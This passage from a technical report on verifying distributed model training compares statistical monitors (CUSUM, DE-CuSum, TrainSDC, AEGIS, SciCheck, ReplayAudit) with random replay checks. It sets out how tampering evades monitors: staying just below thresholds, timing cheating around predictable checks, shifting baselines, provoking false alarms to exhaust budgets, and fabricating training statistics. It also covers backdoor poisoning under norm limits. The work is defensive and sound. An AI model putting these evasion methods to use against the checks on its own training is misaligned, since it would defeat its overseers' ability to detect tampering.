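The usual remedy is to predict each value from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but makes a lasting attack harder to detect, because the prediction absorbs part of the shift. If half of each deviation carries over to the next value, a lasting shift of 1σ in the original signal moves the prediction errors by only about 0.58 of their own standard deviation. By the formula for delay, detection takes three times as long. Xie and colleagues describe versions of CUSUM for correlated data that keep the logarithmic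 relationship, but to use them the coordinator must know how each value depends on earlier ones.

If honest training raises the monitored value by just 0.01σ per step, a CUSUM with a fixed mean, k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 will usually give a false alarm within 100 steps. A moving baseline prevents this, but it can also adapt to a slow attack and miss it.

### A threshold sweep on two language models

Measured false-alarm rates are therefore more useful than rates calculated from a normal distribution. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) reports measured rates for a system that protects training against hardware faults. The researchers trained two language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on six GPUs and injected errors by flipping random bits, but did not test the system against an attacker.

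The system includes a monitor called the residual gain guard. A language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. The monitor measures how much these additions change the overall magnitude of the numbers in four selected layers, and compares each GPU's measurement with the median of the other five. All six GPUs hold the same parameters, so a trend that affects them equally cancels out.

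The monitor scores each difference using the median and the median absolute deviation of recent differences. Over 100 steps of honest training, the highest score at each of the 16 monitored points (eight per model) ranged from 4 to 10, and it exceeded 5 at ten of them. Normally distributed noise would rarely produce a score above 5.

Xia and colleagues therefore set the limit at α times the highest score among the 100 honest steps and a window of about 64 recent ones. To choose α, they measured false alarms on 200 more honest steps. They also measured recall, the share of injected faults that triggered an alarm, using 48 faults that corrupted 10 numbers each and 48 that corrupted 100,000 each.

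| Model | α | False alarms in 200 steps | Recall, 10 numbers | Recall, 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.0 | 33 (16.5%) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 1.5 | 3 (1.5%) | 35% | 85% |
| Llama | 2.0 | 1 (0.5%) | 35% | 85% |
| Llama | 2.5 or 3.0 | 0 | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen | 1.0 | 17 (8.5%) | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen | 1.5 to 3.0 | 0 | 15% | 67% |

They chose α = 2.5, the lowest setting without false alarms on either model. Altenbernd and colleagues chose their sensitivity of 0.05 in a similar way. The perfect recall on Llama at α = 1 may be partly coincidence, because one honest step in six also triggered an alarm at that setting.

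Above 1.5, raising the limit reduced false alarms without losing any recall, but in the Gaussian example every increase delayed detection. The difference probably arises because a flipped bit can change a number by an enormous factor or hardly at all, so few faults fall just above the limit. An attacker who knows the limit could aim just below it, and raising α would then let the attacker make larger changes undetected.

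Seeing no false alarms in 200 steps is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, since a true rate as high as 1.5% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Xia and colleagues therefore ran a longer test of 814 honest steps each on Llama and Qwen. They got one false alarm, on Llama, in the 1,628 steps (0.061%).

At that rate, the 100,000-step run would have about 61 false alarms. If each one leads to recomputing a single step, as in TrainSDC, they add 61 steps, well within the budget of 1,000. If each leads to a 100-step replay, they add 6,100 steps, six times the budget. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single observed alarm. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 340 alarms per 100,000 steps, assuming the rate stays constant throughout a run about sixty times as long as the two tests combined.

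### Why most alarms are false

When faults and attacks are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. If a problem begins at a fraction r of steps, the monitor detects a fraction d of problems, and a fraction a of honest steps cause false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·a)

Xia and colleagues cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent data corruption could affect Gemini training every one to two weeks. At Covenant-72B's pace, the 100,000-step run takes 49 days, so it would have roughly five such events. With α = 2.5, the complete TrainSDC system detected 67% of the faults injected into the forward pass. At that rate, the run would have three or four real alarms and 61 false ones, so about 5% of alarms would be real. If the run had a single attack and the detection rate were the same, about 1% of alarms would be real.

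If the system detected every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 5% to about 8%. A tenfold reduction in false alarms would raise it to 35%.

Having 61 false alarms per run is acceptable if each alarm only leads to recomputing one step. It would be unacceptable if the coordinator banned a worker after every alarm, because about 18 of every 19 bans would be unjust. Running a full check before each ban would prevent most of the unjust ones. If the check wrongly rejects 0.433% of honest work, the highest rate in Su and colleagues' test on 3,000 steps, the 61 false alarms lead to about 0.26 wrongful rejections per run. If the check also confirms every real fault, more than 90% of the rejections are correct.

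### Keeping checkpoints long enough

In the earlier example, an attack began at step 40,000 and the coordinator detected it at step 40,250. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint after every hundredth step. If the coordinator keeps only the last three checkpoints, from steps 40,000, 40,100 and 40,200, all of them include the attack's effects. If it keeps four, it can return to step 39,900 and repeat 350 steps.

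To survive a detection delay of L steps, the coordinator needs at least L/S + 1 checkpoints, rounded up, where S is the number of steps between checkpoints. L should be a long but plausible delay, because the average is too short. With the three-sigma limit, a 1σ attack goes undetected for 44 steps on average, but one in a hundred goes undetected for more than 200. For an attack half as large, one in a hundred goes undetected for more than about 740 steps, so the coordinator needs nine checkpoints. Hardware faults can take much longer to find, and Zheng and colleagues estimated that the rarest would pollute ten or more checkpoints.

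Keeping every checkpoint from the run would take about 288 TB for a model of 72 billion parameters, but the coordinator can thin out the older ones. It could keep the two most recent checkpoints at multiples of 100 steps, the two most recent at multiples of 200, and so on, doubling up to 51,200 and counting the starting state as step 0. This takes at most 20 copies, or about 5.8 TB. For any attack that began more than 100 steps ago, one of these copies predates the attack and is less than four times as old as the attack. With fewer checkpoints to return to, the coordinator may have to repeat more training.

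CUSUM also helps the coordinator choose a checkpoint. Bourazas estimates that the change began just after the sum was last at zero. Chance can make the sum start rising before or after the attack does, so the coordinator should also replay the segment before the chosen checkpoint.

An attack that begins near the end of a run may not trigger a check before the run finishes. With the three-sigma limit, a 1σ attack that begins 40 steps before the end has a 40% chance of never triggering one. A coordinator that relies on triggers should therefore run full checks on the last few hundred steps before it accepts the model.

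### Letting past observations decide when to look again

Recording the loss or the gradient norm takes almost no extra computation, but some observations, such as testing a worker's update on separate data, take a significant amount. The coordinator can save computation by making these observations less often while everything seems normal, then make them more often once something looks wrong.

Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, developed a method of this kind, which they later named DE-Shiryaev. It tracks the probability p that a change has already happened and uses two thresholds. It skips the next observation when p is below the lower threshold, takes it when p is between the two, and raises an alarm when p is above the upper one. The method assumes a known probability ρ that a change occurs at the next step if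 none has happened yet, so p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ even when an observation is skipped. When the method takes an observation, it also adjusts p according to how much more likely the observed value would be after a change than before.

Suppose ρ = 0.01 and the lower threshold is 0.2. Starting from p = 0, the method skips 23 steps before p passes 0.2. It then takes an observation, measured in standard deviations from the honest mean, and tests for a shift of 0.8σ. If the observation is −0.5, p falls to about 0.12 and the method skips another ten steps. If it is 1.5, p rises to about 0.40 and the method takes the next observation immediately.

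In simulations with a 1σ shift, the two-threshold method used up to 70% fewer observations before the change than checking every step, and took at most 10% longer to detect the change. Banerjee and Veeravalli also compared it with skipping observations at random. It was clearly better when changes were rare, but no better when they were frequent.

They show that comparison only in graphs, but another of their simulations allows a rough estimate of the difference. With a shift of 0.75σ and one change every 10,000 steps on average, the method used 9.6% of the observations before the change and took 76 steps to detect it. Checking every step would have taken about 43 steps. Random skipping at the same rate would have taken roughly 440, because it continues to skip nine out of ten observations after the change.

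*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents DE-CuSum, which can be used without knowing how often changes occur. It works like CUSUM, except that the sum can fall below zero. When it does, the method skips observations and adds a fixed amount at each skipped step until the sum is back at zero. If the sum has fallen to −0.5 and the fixed amount is 0.1, the method skips five steps. It therefore skips more steps when the latest observations were stronger evidence of honest training.

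In simulations of DE-CuSum with a 0.75σ shift, using half of the observations added only a small delay, and using a quarter added about six steps. If false alarms come every 1,000 steps, the CUSUM approximation gives a delay of about 17 steps when using every observation and 48 when using a random quarter of them. DE-CuSum's delay with a quarter of the observations would be about 23 steps.

These savings depend on noisy observations. If each observation is a full, conclusive check, a clean result resets DE-Shiryaev's p to zero. The method then waits the same number of steps before every check, 23 in the example above, which makes it a fixed schedule that a worker can predict.

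Both methods also assume that the coordinator knows exactly how the values are distributed before and after the change. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, call this a key limitation. Their method requires only a known family of possible distributions after the change, and they design it for the one that is hardest to detect. For shifts of at least 0.5σ, this would be a shift of exactly 0.5σ. The distribution before the change must still be known and constant, which is difficult in training, and an attacker can choose a shift smaller than any in the family.

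The guarantees also don't cover a change that responds to the detector. Banerjee and Veeravalli limit DE-CuSum's worst-case delay by capping the number of steps it can skip in a row. The limit on delay holds even if an attack starts at the worst possible moment, but only if the attack continues once observations resume. A worker that knows the rule and the latest result can work out when the next observation is due, tamper with the steps before it and behave honestly when it comes.

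## Finding the attacks a monitor cannot see

Each falsified step raises an attacker's risk of being caught under random checks, but may not under triggered checks. If tampering leaves the monitored value unchanged, only a false alarm can trigger a check that exposes it. Suppose a coordinator has one false alarm per 100,000 steps and checks a single step each time. An attacker that falsifies 300 steps then escapes 99.7% of the time, compared with 5% under random checks at a 1% rate. After 10,000 falsified steps, it still escapes about 90% of the time. If the tampering instead makes the monitored value steadier than it would be in honest training, the false alarms stop, and the coordinator misses the attack however long it lasts.

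Tampering can escape a monitor for four reasons:

- The harm doesn't move the signal.
- Each change is too small to notice, but the changes add up.
- Bad rounds that the coordinator accepted shift the baseline.
- The attacker provokes false alarms until the budget for checks runs out.

### Harm that doesn't move the signal

Suppose one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger that sets off a backdoor, and the backdoor raises the loss on those inputs from 0.5 to 10. The average loss rises by 0.00095, far less than it normally varies. If no test input contains the trigger, the backdoor needn't change the average at all.

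Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, trained a small classifier of clothing images with one malicious client in ten. The finished model classified 93.4% of clean images correctly, and the backdoor trigger worked every time. A defence that cut the trigger's success rate to 0.7% also lowered clean accuracy to 92.2%, so a coordinator using accuracy alone would have chosen the model with the backdoor.

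Hardware faults can also do lasting damage without a visible jump in the loss. Xia and colleagues flipped bits in different parts of two small language models at 1% of training steps. They compared the loss, at its worst point and at the end of training, with that of a fault-free run.

The damage depended heavily on where the errors occurred. A language model's attention mechanism compares "queries" with "keys" to decide which earlier words matter, then passes on "values" from those words. Errors in the values and in the later layers caused the largest jumps in the loss, but these jumps faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Later operations shrink these errors, but the model still attends to the wrong words and learns from the result. The pattern persisted when Xia and colleagues injected faults a tenth as often, chose another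 layer or corrupted a different number of values.

They also compared protection methods on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, injecting faults throughout about 800 steps. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in fault-free training when each fault corrupted 10 or 100,000 numbers.

| Method | Llama, 10 | Llama, 100,000 | Qwen, 10 | Qwen, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0172 | diverged | 0.0230 | diverged |
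| Loss-spike trigger | 0.0172 | 0.115 | 0.0217 | 0.125 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' trigger | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 |
| TrainSDC | below 0.0001 | 0.0006 | below 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The loss-spike trigger prevented divergence but did almost nothing against the smaller faults. With Altenbernd and colleagues' trigger, which monitors the update size and the gradient norm, the smaller faults did more damage than the larger ones, probably because fewer of them set it off.

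TrainSDC's advantage comes partly from better detection and partly from scaling the loss. It multiplies the loss by 2^15 before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards, which makes a flipped bit less likely to enlarge a gradient. On Llama, this scaling alone reduced the damage done by the smaller faults from 0.0172 to 0.0003. Recomputing the queries and keys alone reduced it only to 0.0169, because faults elsewhere continued to do harm.

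Ma and colleagues studied real faults on 15 defective machines from a cloud provider. They ran the same deterministic training on each one and on a healthy machine. During pretraining, the loss was nearly the same on both, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly drifted from the healthy one. A coordinator can measure this drift only if it has a healthy copy to compare against.

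The drift doesn't necessarily make the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's answers no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one defective machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model got every question in one test wrong.

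### How far a model can move inside the band

Let w(t) be the parameters after step t, and suppose the coordinator accepts a step if it changes them by at most b:

‖w(t) − w(t−1)‖ ≤ b

The total distance can't exceed the sum of the steps, so

‖w(t) − w(0)‖ ≤ b · t

The model reaches this bound if every step has the full length b and points in the same direction. Steps in random directions mostly cancel out, so t of them move the model only about b√t. With b = 1, 10,000 steps move the model about 100 if their directions are random and 10,000 if they all point the same way.

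An attacker can stay well below the limit on update norm and still move the model a long way. Suppose an honest update has a norm of 1 and the attacker adds a change of 0.1 at right angles to it. The norm rises to √1.01, or about 1.005, which hardly any monitor would detect. After 10,000 steps, changes in the same direction add up to 1,000.

Honest training may undo some of this displacement. If each step removes 1% of what has accumulated, the displacement levels off at 10 instead of growing to 1,000. The bound b · t is therefore an upper limit, and the actual displacement may be much smaller. But honest training corrects only changes that raise the loss on honest data, and a backdoor may not raise it.

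*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved a related result for rules that combine the workers' gradients without using past rounds. For any such rule, with enough workers, there is a training problem on which the attackers cause an error of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how strongly the loss pulls the model back to its optimum. Further training doesn't remove this error, which grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

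The coordinator can instead limit the distance from a trusted reference r:

‖w(t) − r‖ ≤ B

This caps the total movement at B, regardless of the number of steps. But if honest training moves the model a net distance v per step in a steady direction, B has to be at least v · t by step t. The coordinator must therefore widen the band or replace the reference.

If the coordinator adopts the current model as the new reference every R steps, the model can move by up to B in each period and B · t/R over t steps. With B = 5 and R = 1,000, that is 500 over a run of 100,000 steps. The limit again grows with time, but more slowly. To rule out hidden drift, the coordinator would have to replay the whole period before each replacement, and so repeat the entire run. Replaying a sample of steps takes less computation but leaves some risk of missing drift.

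A limit on the global model norm is much weaker than either of these because it does not restrict the model's direction, so two models with a norm of 200 can be up to 400 apart.

### Backdoors under norm limits

Norm limits have been a common defence against backdoors in federated learning since 2019. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested one on an image classifier. When attackers tried to plant a backdoor in one round with greatly enlarged updates, the limit cut the trigger's success rate from 99.4% to zero. When attackers spread their work over 300 rounds, with a tenth of the clients malicious, the limit cut the rate only from 58.2% to 48.9% for a simple trigger and from 96.9% to 90.0% for an optimised one. The optimised trigger still worked more than half the time 299 rounds after the attack ended. These attackers didn't know which defence the server used.

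In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed attackers who know the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round. One such client out of 20 defeated the norm limit. Its trigger worked 90% of the time, and the model still classified 88% of clean images correctly. The most resistant of the seven defences they tested failed with four malicious clients. The assumption that attackers know every honest update is extreme, but an attacker who knows only the norm limit can still send the largest update it allows.

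Fenaux and colleagues argue that any rule must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it will also accept a malicious update that is close enough to them. A server can tighten the norm limit, but they found that every limit loose enough for useful training also let the attack through.

### Accepted tampering that shifts the baseline

If a monitor bases its accepted range on recent values, each bad value it accepts can widen that range. Suppose the upper limit is 2.5 times the largest value in a recent window. A value just below the limit enters the window and can make the next limit nearly 2.5 times as high. Five such values can raise the limit almost a hundredfold.

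TrainSDC multiplies recent values by 2.5 in this way, but it never records a step that its monitor rejected, and at each step it leaves out the GPU that deviates most. These safeguards protect the baseline from one faulty GPU but not from two that deviate together. Two similar deviations may not raise an alarm either, because the largest score has to be at least 1.5 times the second largest. That is reasonable for independent hardware faults, but not for workers that cooperate.

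### False alarms that use up the budget

If each alarm triggers a 100-step replay, ten alarms exhaust the budget of 1,000 steps. A worker that provokes one alarm every 1,000 steps uses up the budget by step 10,000, leaving the coordinator unable to run checks for the remaining 90% of the run. The worker may be able to trigger each alarm with an unusual but correct result, in which case the replay finds nothing wrong.

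The coordinator might respond by widening the band, which lets attackers deviate further without triggering a replay. It could instead limit how many replays each worker can cause, but then it has to decide what to do with a worker that reaches the limit. Ignoring further alarms lets that worker cheat, and excluding it may punish an honest participant with unusual data.

### Monitoring each worker

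The coordinator can detect much smaller errors if it examines each worker's contribution before averaging. Wilkerson and colleagues examine only the biases in the model's last layer, a few constants that shift its score for each possible answer. When one in ten workers was malicious, this check reduced a trigger's success rate on an image task from 91.0% to 8.3%, but clean accuracy also fell from 79.5% to 73.7%.

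The method became unreliable when there were more attackers and the clients' data differed. On handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, the trigger worked 0.84% of the time when 10% of clients were attackers and 98.7% of the time when 30% were. Adding a rule that reverses changes too few clients agree on cut the 98.7% to 1.5%. The bias test also removes at least half the clients every round, even if all are honest, because it accepts only those whose largest bias change is below the median.

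Dao and colleagues compared six detectors on the image classifier. The best, a version of Krum, caught 83% of the malicious updates that used a simple trigger, and 83% of the updates it flagged were malicious. But it had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers supplied the expected number of malicious updates in each round.

Another detector caught 99% of the updates from attackers with an optimised trigger, but only 13.5% of the updates it flagged were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had flagged every client. The trigger still worked every time. Dao and colleagues found that triggers of this kind could fool the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had changed the model, so even a perfect check of the training wouldn't remove the whole threat.

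Comparing workers with their peers can also suppress honest but rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, with half the examples from one class and a quarter from another. Models trained with Krum or either of two kinds of median learned only those two classes, although there were no attackers.

### Accumulating evidence

Karimireddy and colleagues defend against small, repeated changes by replacing each worker's gradient with a moving average of its gradients, called momentum. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging with β = 0.9 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 23% of its original value but leaves a constant bias unchanged. A bias of half the original standard deviation is then 2.2 times the standard deviation of the averaged noise, or 7 times with β = 0.99.

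Momentum provably makes training converge when the coordinator combines it with a suitable robust averaging rule. The proof assumes that all workers draw data from the same distribution and that the same workers remain malicious throughout. If different workers can be malicious in each round, no method can guarantee convergence. An open network that lets banned workers return under new names comes close to this. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors.

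Engineers who protect industrial plants also face tampering that stays within normal limits. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed judging a detector by the most harm an attacker can do undetected at a given false-alarm rate. They compared a limit on single readings with a test that accumulates deviations in a water-treatment test plant, setting both to a 1% probability of false alarms. Only the accumulating test detected a pump that ignored commands to switch off.

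This measure also shows what CUSUM can and can't do for training. The running sum grows by at least z − k at each step, so if it starts at zero and stays below h for t steps, the deviations z add up to at most

k · t + h

With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, an attacker can accumulate 505 standard deviations of drift in 1,000 steps without CUSUM detecting it. A three-sigma limit with nearly the same false-alarm rate allows 3,000, about six times as much. The drift still grows with time under CUSUM.

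An attacker can also pause so that the cumulative sum falls again. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that CUSUM assumes a persistent change and takes longer to detect intermittent attacks. Detection takes even longer if the coordinator has set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

### Randomising the threshold

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) draws the threshold at random for each period to make it harder for attackers to stay just below it. The attacker may know the possible values and their probabilities, but not the current value.

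Suppose the threshold is 3σ with probability 1/4 and 4σ with probability 3/4, and the harm is proportional to the size of the deviation. An attacker that stays just below 3σ always escapes detection. One that stays just below 4σ does a third more harm but escapes only three quarters of the time. If a detected attack achieves nothing, both cause the same expected harm, so the attacker gains nothing from the higher threshold. With normally distributed noise, there is a false alarm about every 2,800 steps, compared with every 741 steps if the threshold were always 3σ.

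Randomising the threshold isn't always worthwhile. Under Umsonst and colleagues' formula, it is best to always use the highest threshold if false alarms are disruptive enough compared with the harm an attack can do. The method also never detects an attacker who stays below the lowest threshold. Their analysis covers attacks on sensors in control systems, where detection ends the attack before the attacker benefits. It applies to training only if the coordinator undoes the damage and the attacker cannot work out the current threshold from the checks it notices.

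### Checking the hidden computations directly

If errors in a computation leave no visible trace, the coordinator can repeat the computation. TrainSDC computes the queries and keys in every layer twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. In Xia and colleagues' tests, this caught every error they planted in those computations. The complete system slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

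Of the 797 faults that the system missed elsewhere in the forward pass, 29% were in the attention weights and the scores that determine them. The number of misses in these two places was the same whether a fault corrupted 10 numbers or 100,000. The monitor apparently can't detect such errors at any size, so a coordinator should recompute these results too to catch them.

This protection works against transient faults on honest machines. A defective chip could make the same mistake twice, and a dishonest worker could report matching fingerprints without doing the work. Detecting either problem requires a second machine. Ma and colleagues tried checksums for matrix multiplication, found them unreliable on their defective hardware and concluded that recomputation may be the best solution. They suggest using a spare copy of the model to repeat one worker's computation at each step and comparing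 the gradients. With 100 workers, this would add about 1% to the computation and could check each worker once every 100 steps.

Since recomputation can't detect backdoors that come from poisoned data, Fenaux and colleagues try to remove them by briefly retraining the model on 2,000 trusted images. This removes weak backdoors, but a single malicious client could plant one strong enough to survive. They therefore combine retraining with outlier detection, which is better at stopping large changes. Their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, including attacks by clients with full knowledge of the defence. They conjecture that some combination can stop backdoors of every strength. The defence requires the coordinator to have clean data that represent the task.

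### Testing a monitor with planted tampering

Before relying on a monitor, the coordinator should tamper with copies of its own training run and count what the monitor misses:

1. Make copies of the run from a trusted checkpoint and keep them separate from the real model. Continue several of them honestly to measure how much the results vary without tampering.
2. Set the tolerance band on some of the honest steps, then count false alarms on others. Don't adjust the band after seeing the attack results without repeating the test on new runs.
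3. Plant tampering for each of the four reasons: a harmless test backdoor, small changes in a constant direction, gradual changes to the baseline, and repeated false alarms. For hardware faults, corrupt each type of computation separately.
4. Vary the size, duration and starting point of the tampering and the number of workers involved. Include brief, intermittent and late attacks.
5. Run each test once with a tester who doesn't know the monitor and once with a tester who knows its rules and thresholds. A large difference means that the protection depends on secrecy.
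6. Measure the harm independently of the monitor. For a backdoor, test the trigger before, during and after the attack, as Dao and colleagues do. For a fault, compare the final model with the honest copies.
7. Report the miss rate, the delay and the greatest undetected harm for each type of tampering. An average can hide a type that the monitor always misses. Even with no misses in 60 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.
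8. Assign a direct check to every type that the monitor misses and that does serious harm, then repeat the test. Test again after changes to the model, the data, the learning rate or the number of workers.

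## Comparing and combining the two under one budget

A coordinator that uses both methods must split one budget among the monitor, the checks its alarms trigger and the scheduled checks. The best split depends on what each method catches that the other misses. Only a few studies have used both on the same training runs, and their results differ between hardware faults and cheating.

### AEGIS: sensing errors, then verifying them

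AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance, monitors individual calculations instead of the loss or the gradient norm. A sensor on the GPU tests each protected result as soon as the calculation finishes. If the result looks wrong, the sensor saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part and adds the case to a queue. A verifier checks the queued cases later, and AEGIS reports a fault only if the verifier confirms it. Pipeline-parallel training leaves GPUs idle whenever one stage waits for another, and the verifier runs during those gaps. It checks any remaining cases in a short slot at the end of each step.

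The sensors rely on two properties of the training calculations:

- Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, has a simple checksum. To test C = AB, the sensor adds up each row of C. It also adds up each row of B and multiplies A by those totals, which should give the same answer with far less work. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the first row of C is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and 1 · 11 + 2 · 15 is also 41. If a fault turns 22 into 26, the totals no longer match.
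- Training often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. On a healthy GPU, both versions match bit for bit, so the sensor stores a short fingerprint of each and the verifier compares them. The repetition adds nothing to the cost of checking, because training needs it anyway.

Large models usually store results in a 16-bit format, and in Lei and colleagues' tests the rounding noise hid flipped bits from the checksum. GPUs keep their running totals in a 32-bit format before rounding them, so AEGIS computes the checksum before that rounding. With 16-bit checksums, an error had to be about 10,000 times as large to be equally easy to detect.

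Of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected in 35 million GPU-hours, only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. Fingerprints detected 12 of the 18, and checksums and related warnings detected the other six. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as operators removed the faulty GPUs.

AEGIS kept the slowdown at 0.86% by running the checksums on only a random sample of calculations. Running them on all calculations slowed training by 1.6% on average, or 2.4% for a version that covers more types of multiplication. The slowdown grew roughly in proportion to the sampling rate. AEGIS therefore already combines the two methods, because it selects calculations at random for the checksum sensors to examine, then uses the sensors' readings to choose which ones get a full check.

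To find faults that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues also periodically replayed deterministic training jobs across the cluster and investigated unexpected crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't protect. The crash investigation probably found it, because they report that the losses in the replays always agreed, although they also mention periodic replay as an example of the methods that found additional errors.

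AEGIS therefore found 18 of the 19 known incidents, or 95%, but the true share may be lower. The replays compared losses, which many faults barely change, and a fault that appears once in hundreds of millions of calculations may not recur during a replay. AEGIS had also removed most of the known faulty GPUs before the replays ran. The deployment shows that a trigger can find many faults with little overhead, but not how many a replay schedule with the same budget would have found.

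A separate warning system in AEGIS compared each GPU's checksum discrepancies with those of its peers. It gave 21 warnings, 11 of which came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU in which offline tests found no fault, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common. At least half the warnings were therefore real, far more than the 5% estimated earlier for a monitor with 61 false alarms per run. The system achieved this by warning only about enormous discrepancies, such as one a million times the group's 90th percentile.

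All these results concern hardware faults, but a dishonest owner could switch off the sensor or submit the same fingerprint twice. The sensor's tolerance band would also help an attacker, because AEGIS raises the limit when a discrepancy exceeds it, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again only after a quiet period. With doubling, ten alarms without a quiet period would raise the limit about a thousandfold.

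TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues, always recomputes the queries and keys, monitors the other forward computations and scales the gradients. On Llama, with faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, recomputation alone and monitoring alone each left the final loss 0.090 too high. With scaling alone, the gradients overflowed. Using all three reduced the excess loss to 0.0006. But TrainSDC slows training by at least 1.65%, which exceeds the 1% budget in the running example.

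### SciCheck: gradient statistics and random replay

Nguyen and colleagues tested a monitor and random replay against cheating. In SciCheck, one scientist trains a model according to a published plan, and a verifying scientist decides whether to accept the run. The verifier first trains a reference model under the same plan. Both scientists record at least 13 statistics for every batch, including the loss, the gradient norm and the share of positive gradient values. The submitted run has to pass two tests:

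1. A statistical judge compares the run's statistics with those of the reference run. It combines a neural network that looks for unusual sequences, a minimum value for a quantity called the effective signal, and a search for copied stretches.
2. The verifier replays ten random segments of 50 steps each, starting from checkpoints that the scientist has committed to. It measures the distance between the replayed and the submitted final parameters, and divides it by the distance that the parameters moved during the replay. The limit is normally ten times the largest error from replays of the verifier's own run.

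The main experiment had 1,620 submitted runs of three kinds of small network, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some of the cheating scientists flipped the signs of randomly chosen gradient values at every step. Others corrupted part of the training data, or stopped early and invented the rest of the record.

The effective signal is the square of the average gradient value divided by the average of the squared values. Flipping the sign of a share s of the values leaves their squares unchanged but multiplies the average by about 1 − 2s. The effective signal therefore falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its original level, or 64% for s = 0.1 and 16% for s = 0.3. The verifier rejected runs with less than 40% of the reference run's effective signal, so the test should catch sign flips once they affect roughly 14% to 18% of the values.

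| Cheating | Caught by the effective signal | Caught by replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of signs flipped | 0% to 29% | 100% |
| 30% or 50% of signs flipped | 100% | 100% |
| Last 10% of the run fabricated | not distinguishable from honest runs | 51% to 69% |
| Last 30% fabricated | not distinguishable from honest runs | 96% to 98% |
| Last 50% fabricated | not distinguishable from honest runs | 100% |

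Replay also caught every run with corrupted data, because the verifier used the correct data from the plan.

The fabricated runs looked honest because the scientist copied their statistics from the last epoch (one pass through the data) it had really trained and added a little noise. Nguyen and colleagues tried three anomaly detectors, and none could reliably tell fabricated runs from honest ones. Given one of each, a detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The search for copied stretches also missed the copying because of the added noise.

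A better detector wouldn't solve this problem, because the scientist supplies the statistics. The scientist could train one model honestly, record its statistics and submit them with a different model. The verifier can rule this out only by recomputing some of the numbers.

The escape rates for replay roughly matched the formula (1 − s)^k. With ten segments, the formula gives 35%, 3% and 0.1% for runs with 10%, 30% and 50% fabricated, and the measured rates were 31% to 49%, 2% to 4%, and zero. The highest rate came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 runs escaped. In 21 of those, the random draw missed every fabricated segment. In the other, the verifier drew a segment whose first 35 steps were real, and its error was 0.58, below the limit of 0.65. The limit was that high because the GPU calculations for this network weren't exactly reproducible.

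Replay alone was as accurate as the full system on two of the three networks and slightly more accurate on the image classifier, where the statistical judge rejected extra honest runs. The judge also took far longer than replay. For one network with 300,000 parameters, training took 25 seconds and verification took 52, of which replaying the ten segments took 0.38. The reference run and the judge took most of the rest. The verifier also uses the reference run to set the replay limit, but a short calibration like OVIG's might be enough for that.

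These results come from models less than a hundred-thousandth the size of Covenant-72B, and the attackers didn't adapt to the checks. Nguyen and colleagues also point out two gaps in the replay. A scientist who tampers with only one segment has a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught. And if the verifier reveals its choices after each epoch, the scientist knows that no more segments will be checked once the tenth has been revealed. Choosing each segment independently would fix the second problem, because the scientist wouldn't know the total number of checks.

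### ReplayAudit: using a monitor to choose the steps

A monitor can also direct the random checks towards suspicious steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compared this approach with uniform random checks on outsourced fine-tuning. The provider commits to a record of the loss and update norm at every step. The auditor then scores each step by how unusual these values are and puts the top 15% in a suspicious group. About 80% of the checks go to random steps in this group, and the rest go to random steps from all those not yet chosen, including any left in the group. The auditor uses the scores only to choose which steps to check, never to decide whether a run passes. Each check replays training from the last checkpoint, at most five steps earlier, and sometimes also replays the interval before that checkpoint.

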